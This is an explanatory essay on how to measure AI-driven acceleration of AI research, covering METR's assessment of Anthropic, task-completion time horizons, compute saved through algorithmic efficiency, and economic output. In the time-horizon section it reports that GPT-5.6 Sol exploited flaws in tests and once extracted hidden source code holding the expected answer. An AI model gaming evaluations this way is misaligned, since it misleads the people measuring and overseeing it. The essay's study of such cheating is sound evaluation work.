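Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it withheld evidence including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Full disclosure might not have settled the question, since METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

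METR's estimates compare the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

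A factor of 1.9 means Anthropic's models gained almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how hard the tasks are relative to one another.

That assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR tried different distributions of task difficulty, which in effect stretches or compresses parts of the scale, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The benchmark evidence is therefore weaker than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, and more scores of the same kind would do little to strengthen it.

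The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests two possible reasons it is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to discount the competitors' scores instead.

The unreleased models are the most important evidence for whether there was a one-time jump or a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A single step no longer explains the results when the unreleased models are included, and the estimate rises from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using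 the date when most employees gained access to them.

Some of the 1.9 may still be due to a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. If so, Anthropic made a one-time gain and also sped up, but by less than the main estimate implies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing in both periods, and steady growth can support steady progress but can't explain a change in its pace. This rules out one of the most obvious alternatives to AI as the cause, but not a better use of the same compute, such as a shift towards a more effective kind of training.

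METR's estimate concerns gains on well-specified tasks, whose results are relatively easy to grade. News reports sometimes made it sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate does not mean that Anthropic releases models twice as often or that the models' usefulness in open-ended work is growing twice as fast.

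### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a judgement, not the output of a statistical model. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for the estimate are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The estimate applies to October 2026. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. These two judgements are compatible because a better training method can raise the pace for a while, but once its easy gains run out, the pace falls back unless something else sustains it. METR thinks that by the end of the period, AI was mostly what sustained it.

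The interviews give some idea of how this could happen. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI, even though in informal polls they put the speedup in their own work at about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

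Dividing the actual pace by the pace without AI isolates AI's effect. On the simplest reading of the 80%, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so the factor is 2/1.2, or 1.67. If the 80% refers to proportional growth instead, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Both are close to the 1.7 that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses as the starting point for its forecasts.

The size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, and these uncertainties compound. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 and AI caused half of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by only 1.13. If progress sped up by a factor of 3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by 2.14. METR considers 1.3 and 3 about equally unsurprising, so its report is consistent with either a modest or a very large contribution from AI.

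### Objections and replies

METR lists reasons its figure could be wrong. The true acceleration could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence suggested. It could be lower if factors other than AI matter more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer tests that can measure its strongest models precisely.

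A broader objection is that Anthropic may only be catching up with a change that OpenAI went through earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist made this case in response to METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued since that year. The acceleration of 2024 was mainly in OpenAI's models, which overtook the others and so determined the industry's best score. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but do show one in late 2025, again with a slope about twice as steep, and it is visible in the public index without any internal models. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI and now sets the industry's best score.

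Each company has doubled its pace only once, nostalgebraist argues, so the best scores are not rising four times as fast as they did originally. They would be if reasoning models had doubled the whole industry's pace and AI research assistants had then doubled it again. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI in 2024, when agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's speedup a year later could have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

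This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up during the earlier period. It also fits METR's view that something other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It is less convincing as an account of the whole following year. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic greatly expanded this kind of training some months after that. It also has to explain why METR, after seeing internal data on reinforcement learning, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

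Future scores could help decide between the two accounts. A late switch to a better training method should raise the pace once and then hold it steady, with an eventual slowdown as the method's gains run out. If each model helps researchers more than the last one did, the pace should keep rising. One year of AECI scores is too short to distinguish a straight line from a gentle upward curve, especially when the shape of the scale is in doubt.

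Mowshowitz notes that before the report, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier, published with Claude Opus 5.5, was at least 1.5. Because METR's team expected little and then reported a doubling, they were probably not looking for a dramatic result. But a reader who found the low forecasts reasonable and cannot see the redacted evidence could reasonably settle on a figure below 2.

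Anthropic largely accepted the assessment. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but thought they were necessary because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

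The company's public and private estimates differed in emphasis. According to Brinsa, its public report of August 2026 said that AI had produced a significant speedup, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

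The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

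## Is the length of task an AI can complete a better measure?

Task length is better than a test score for judging how much work people can hand over to an AI, because hours of human work are meaningful outside the test. It is less useful for predicting how fast AI research will go, because the tasks are tidier than real research. METR's estimates for the best models also became very imprecise in 2026, when METR began to run out of tasks long enough to challenge them.

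### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours (√(1 × 4)). If METR has no reliable times for a task, experts estimate its length.
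2. An AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can produce. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

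A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4. The odds are even at one hour, so h is one hour. They fall by a factor of four whenever the tasks become four times as long, so β is 1. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes. For 16-hour tasks, the curve predicts a success rate of about 6%. Real results never fit the curve exactly, so METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

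*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8, and success rates of about 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help with only some of its failures.

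### From 50 minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth each year. The ECI, the index described earlier, also shows faster progress from 2024.

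| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last estimate comes from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, but there was no clear sign of one by November.

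Even people close to the work underestimated this growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, a full working week. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

### When the long tasks run out

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview had a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is nearly twice as long as any task in the set, and only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports. METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

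The shape of the fitted curve can make a better agent look worse. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

A handful of tasks can change the estimated time horizon just as much. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on four published AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

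Cheating caused the largest discrepancy. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

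### How long does a task really take a person?

An error in the human times affects the horizon much more than the trend. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

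Correcting the known errors would also move the estimates in different directions. METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The longest recorded times are probably the most overestimated, and METR's very uncertain correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, in which case the recorded times for those tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

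Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult the tasks were for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while the best models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. It can't easily explain the rapid growth since early 2025, when the best horizon was already about 50 minutes.

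### How much research can people delegate?

The main reason to measure self-improvement by task length is that it helps people decide what to delegate. If an agent can do a day's work but not a month's, a research manager knows roughly what to assign to it. The scale also has no maximum, so it can describe both a model that manages a few seconds of work and one that manages a week. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that the measure's focus on software is an advantage here because much of AI research is software engineering.

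METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Its human completion times come from people who are new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects the length of task an AI can complete to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

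METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement. The new tests in November included some such tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so a week-long horizon on checkable tasks does not measure some of the work that people would need to delegate.

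AI companies' internal data suggest that horizons are much shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated several models' METR horizons from their ECI scores and compared them with the companies' internal results. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

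These ratios probably overstate the weakness of the agents. Naam extrapolated the METR figures rather than measuring them, and some real assignments may be impossible. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent could not average more than 80%. This affects the 50% results less, and they are still modest. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. Success therefore depends heavily on the type of task as well as its length.

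A horizon can also grow because the agent spends more on each task. *METR Time Horizons* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that extra computation at run time has been the main source of recent gains, a claim Ryan Greenblatt disputes. METR checks that agents have enough computation to do their best, so its chart shows what they can do when cost is not held fixed. If a horizon doubles while the cost of a task rises tenfold, a laboratory can delegate longer tasks but may be able to afford fewer of them.

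### Does a longer horizon mean faster research?

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves time only if people can explain the task and check the result quickly. Suppose a task would take a researcher eight hours, explaining it to an agent takes one hour, and checking the result takes another. The researcher does the task alone if the agent fails. With a 50% chance of success, delegating takes 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours on average, a quarter less than working alone. With an 80% chance, it takes 3.6 hours. But if checking takes four hours, delegating with a 50% chance of success takes 9 hours on average, an hour longer than working alone. An agent with a given time horizon can therefore speed up one kind of research and slow down another.

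This is one reason horizons can't be converted into research speed at a fixed rate. *METR Time Horizons* includes a guess that AI companies would do research about twice as fast once models had six-month horizons. METR estimates that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. If AI caused most of that acceleration, as METR believes, the guess was much too cautious, unless Anthropic's unreleased models were far ahead of the public ones.

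A large increase in the horizon can also bring a much smaller increase in pace. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had increased by a factor of about 2 from all causes. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use and research activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

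### A proposal to halt at two months

One proposal would have AI companies halt development once METR's 50% horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This rule would replace OpenAI's threshold for dangerous self-improvement, which the proposal's author considers too permissive and impossible to measure. The author chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept.

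The proposal assumes that there are roughly two years left to prepare, but the time left depends on how many hours count as a month. In 40-hour weeks, two months are about 350 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of one working week takes just over three doublings, or about 11 months at the current pace. If nights and weekends count, two months are about 1,460 hours, and reaching that takes more than seven months longer. METR's times count hours spent on the task, so the 350-hour figure fits its method better.

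Measurement errors would also shift the date. If the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, it would move by about four months. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success rather than failure would move it by more than 16 months. METR would also need much longer tasks. Timing three people on each of 20 two-month tasks would mean paying for about 21,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

The rule would still be easier for outsiders to check than a company's judgement about its own models, provided the independent body could also test unreleased models. METR's public chart omits some important models, and there can be a long delay between the start of a measurement and its publication.

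Two months may also be the wrong limit. Agents could reach it on checkable tasks and still be unable to choose a research question worth two months of work. If the aim is to stop before AI doubles the pace of research, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the limit would come too late. The proposal's author concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, and mainly defends the principle of committing to a limit in advance. To be binding, that commitment would also have to specify the tasks and how to treat cheating, since either could change the result by more than a year's progress.

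## Should improvement be counted as compute saved?

Compute saved is a good measure of improvement as long as the goal stays the same. If a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the compute, it has become better at training, and nobody has to decide how much a point on a test is worth. Over several years the measure is much less reliable, because models gain abilities that models trained with older methods did not have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range, including their error bars, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement each year.

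### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability:

A = 1 / (training compute needed to reach the level)

Only the ratio between two dates matters. If a laboratory needed 1,000 units of compute in one year and 250 two years later for the same result, A rose fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

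Effective compute combines better methods with more chips:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is the training compute the laboratory actually uses, and A equals 1 at the reference date. Their product is the compute the old methods would have needed to produce the new model.

Because the two factors multiply, doubling the rate of progress much more than doubles the growth in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which treats a doubled pace as a warning sign, gives an example in which compute and efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice the rate, the company makes two normal years of progress in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Growth of 18-fold in a year would be only 1.3 times the normal pace, since log 18 / log 9 = 1.3.

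The logarithm also connects this measure to the capability index described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. If efficiency counts the same as compute, 9-fold growth in efficiency is worth about 14 points and 81-fold growth about 29, so the pace doubles on both scales.

Suppose the pace doubles but the supply of chips still grows only 3-fold. Efficiency must then grow 81 / 3 = 27-fold in the year, which is three normal years of gains (3 × 3 × 3). If efficiency normally grows 9-fold, the same reasoning gives 2.5 years of gains. Cotra uses this range, saying efficiency must grow 2.5 to 3 times faster when software alone doubles the pace.

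### Training, running and low-level code

More efficient training reduces the compute needed to produce a model, while more efficient running reduces the compute needed for each answer. More efficient running lets a laboratory run more copies, though no single copy becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give running its own efficiency term, which multiplies the compute available for running models.

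A change that saves compute in training can increase the compute needed to run the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using 10 times as much compute in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But reasoning models use much more compute to run. In an invented case, an old model takes 1,000,000 units of compute to train and 1 unit per answer, while an equally capable reasoning model takes 100,000 units to train and 5 per answer. The reasoning model saves 900,000 units in training but uses 4 more per answer, so after more than 225,000 answers it has used more compute in total.

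Reducing the compute needed to run models matters more to AI research than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Whether faster low-level code saves compute can depend on how compute is measured. A kernel is a short program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. A better kernel often performs the same number of operations in less time, which saves chip-hours but not operations. The chip's maximum speed also limits the gain. A kernel that already runs at half that speed can become at most twice as fast, whereas better training methods have reduced compute by factors of hundreds.

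### What AI has saved so far

AI has found savings mainly where a program can check them with little compute. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early system of this kind, which worked on problems in mathematics and computing. Gemini models wrote candidate algorithms, automated evaluators scored them, and the system developed the better ones further. Kernels suit this method because a program can confirm that the old and new versions give the same output and then time them. A new model architecture is harder to check because testing it takes a whole training run.

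By 2026, models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours for each well-defined optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results from the system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results are hard to convert into compute saved because the problems differ from real training runs and the scores have no common scale.

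In a METR experiment from July 2026 that came closer to real research, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars on model use and chips. The agent was run only once, so exactly where it stalled is uncertain. The pattern still matters for measurement, because an agent can look better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one.

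### Why a much faster part may save little

When one part of a training run gets faster, the rest takes as long as before. If a part accounts for a share s of the run and becomes k times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − s) + s/k

| Share of the run | Speed-up of that part | Time left | Speed-up of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2× | 95% | 1.05× |
| 10% | 10× | 91% | 1.10× |
| 10% | 1,000× | 90% | 1.11× |
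| 50% | 2× | 75% | 1.33× |
| 50% | 10× | 55% | 1.82× |

A company could truthfully announce that its AI had made a kernel 1,000 times as fast, even if the change cut training time by only a tenth. If efficiency normally triples each year, that saving equals about a month of ordinary progress.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why progress might come in spurts. If AI improves only one of two necessary processes, overall efficiency rises quickly at first. The second process then uses nearly all of the compute, so further gains in the first barely matter. Progress speeds up again only if AI learns to improve the second process too.

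Separate savings can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested several well-known improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7 times, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. Therefore, if an AI finds ten improvements that each save 5% when tested alone, a laboratory should test all ten together before it reports the total.

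### How researchers estimate efficiency

Outsiders usually have to infer compute savings from finished models. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute, which companies often keep secret.

The simplest approach is to choose a level of capability and plot the compute of the models that reached it over time. The slope shows how fast the required compute fell. Often the line is based on only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that such lines have produced figures as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

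A second approach is to fit an equation for capability, with compute and time as inputs, to a large set of models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this for pretraining and found that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold increase per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. The effects of good algorithms and large budgets are hard to separate with this method, since the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

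The table also includes *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which applied a similar method to image recognition, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used the line method on recent language models.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5× |
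| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, best guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | All stages of training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

These differences compound quickly. After two years, 3-fold annual growth gives a factor of 9, and 60-fold annual growth gives a factor of 3,600. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* does list three estimates that agree closely, putting the halving time for compute requirements at 6 to 8 months, but it questions what they measure.

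Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the result may depend on which benchmark defines the level of performance. A method that halves the compute needed for good code may save none on translation. It also matters which stages of training are counted, because an estimate for pretraining alone leaves out reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has occurred.

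The highest estimates in the table measure catching up. They track the least compute any model has needed so far to match a given level of capability, often one that a larger model had already reached. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can sometimes train on the larger model's answers. The leading company can't do that, so a 60-fold rate for followers does not show that the leader's effective compute grows as fast.

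### Gains that appear only at large scale

Many estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

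The gain from a new method can be written as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f rises with C, a company can appear to improve its algorithms just by buying more chips.

Suppose a company trains a modern Transformer every year, never changes the method and increases its compute about 4-fold a year, the historical rate. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a simpler Transformer, because that gain is always 2×. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects the fact that the company has invented nothing new.

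Epoch AI considers scale an important part of the explanation but is wary of relying on one study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers extended the trend to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger than those of the largest LSTM runs. The totals also vary between versions of the paper: one gives a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while the ICML abstract gives 6,930-fold. In both versions, nearly 90% of the gain, measured in logarithms, comes from changes that work better at larger scale.

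If this is right, an AI that improves algorithms on a fixed set of chips may achieve less than its efficiency figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

When A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If an AI raises A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, the usual formula A × T gives 10,000, but capability in this model is still 100 because the better algorithms don't help until the laboratory has more compute.

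Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for other methods. An AI with a fixed supply of chips could search for methods that work well in small runs. But it would still have trouble identifying ideas that look useless in a small experiment but may save a lot of compute in a full training run.

### Better data and new abilities

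Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI thinks data accounts for most of the gains and points out that the algorithms seem to have changed little. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between them, which is hard to explain by differences in design. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web text to carefully filtered text and to examples written by other models.

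Experiments with public data suggest a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues report that most of the web datasets in one large comparison differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3. That comparison does not cover the data that leading companies write or buy for particular skills, so it can't settle the question.

A measured saving from better data can also leave out the compute used to produce that data. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is about a 33-fold saving for someone who already has BERT, but the saving is much smaller for someone starting from nothing, who has to train BERT first.

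The measure breaks down when no amount of compute would have let the old method reach the new result. In an invented example, an old method's score on a test is

score = 60% − 40% / √C

where C is its compute. The score rises with C but never reaches 60%. A new method reaches each of the following scores with 1 unit of compute, after successive improvements.

| Score of the new method | Compute the old method would need | Apparent gain in efficiency |
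|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 units | 16× |
| 55% | 64 units | 64× |
| 59% | 1,600 units | 1,600× |
| 60% | No amount is enough | Undefined |

Near the old method's limit, a small increase in the score produces a very large increase in measured efficiency. Past the limit, the old method can't reach the score with any amount of compute, so the savings can't be calculated. Researchers could switch to a newer reference method, but then they could no longer express progress since the start as a single ratio.

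It is often unclear whether a new ability can be counted as compute saved. A small model trained to follow instructions can match a larger one without that training, so part of the benefit converts into compute. It is much harder to say how large a 2019-style language model would have to be to complete a week-long software project, or whether any size would be enough.

### What a saving is worth

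Within these limits, compute saved has advantages over a benchmark score. Halving the compute required counts as the same improvement whether it falls from 100 units to 50 or from 10 to 5. Compute also has a price, so people can compare a saving with the cost of finding it. Saturation is less of a problem too, because a laboratory can keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same score even after scores on the test can't go any higher.

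Economists can also put efficiency directly into a growth model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return on research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, the return is log 3 / log 3 = 1. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold while effort still triples, the return is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. Uncertainty about past efficiency therefore carries over into forecasts of how much a larger research effort would achieve.

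Better data could narrow the range, but laboratories have commercial reasons to withhold it, as Anthropic did with the estimates of algorithmic progress in METR's assessment. Even the compute used to train leading models since 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast efficiency is growing inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns in their model. They ask companies to publish training compute, which would help outsiders estimate efficiency without revealing how particular methods work.

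The usual figures also leave out the compute used to find a saving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and similar work. If a new method halves the compute needed for the final run but not for experiments, the company saves about 5% of its research compute. A method with the same measured efficiency gain could save much more if it also reduced the compute used in experiments.

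A saving also doesn't determine how the freed compute is used. A laboratory could train a larger model, run more experiments or serve more customers, and each choice leads to a different kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case in which AI becomes ever better at finding efficient algorithms without improving much at other work. Efficiency would then accelerate, but economic output would not.

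## Could economic output be the measure?

Economic output is a good measure of how useful AI is to the people who pay for it, but a poor way to notice self-improvement early. An AI can make its successors much better before anyone outside the laboratory uses them. Economic output can also change for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a price war. Tests that use tasks people are paid to do avoid some of these problems because researchers can run them before a model goes on sale.

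### Four economic quantities

The economic output of AI can mean several things. A developer's revenue is the money customers pay it. The market value of the work AI can do is what people would charge for the same work. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces, and productivity is output per hour worked. Broad indicators, such as the world's energy use, respond only to changes large enough to reshape the physical economy.

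Suppose clients would have rejected an agent's building plans, but the agent rewrites its scaffold and can now draw plans they would accept. The edit would affect the four quantities at very different times. The delays are rough guesses.

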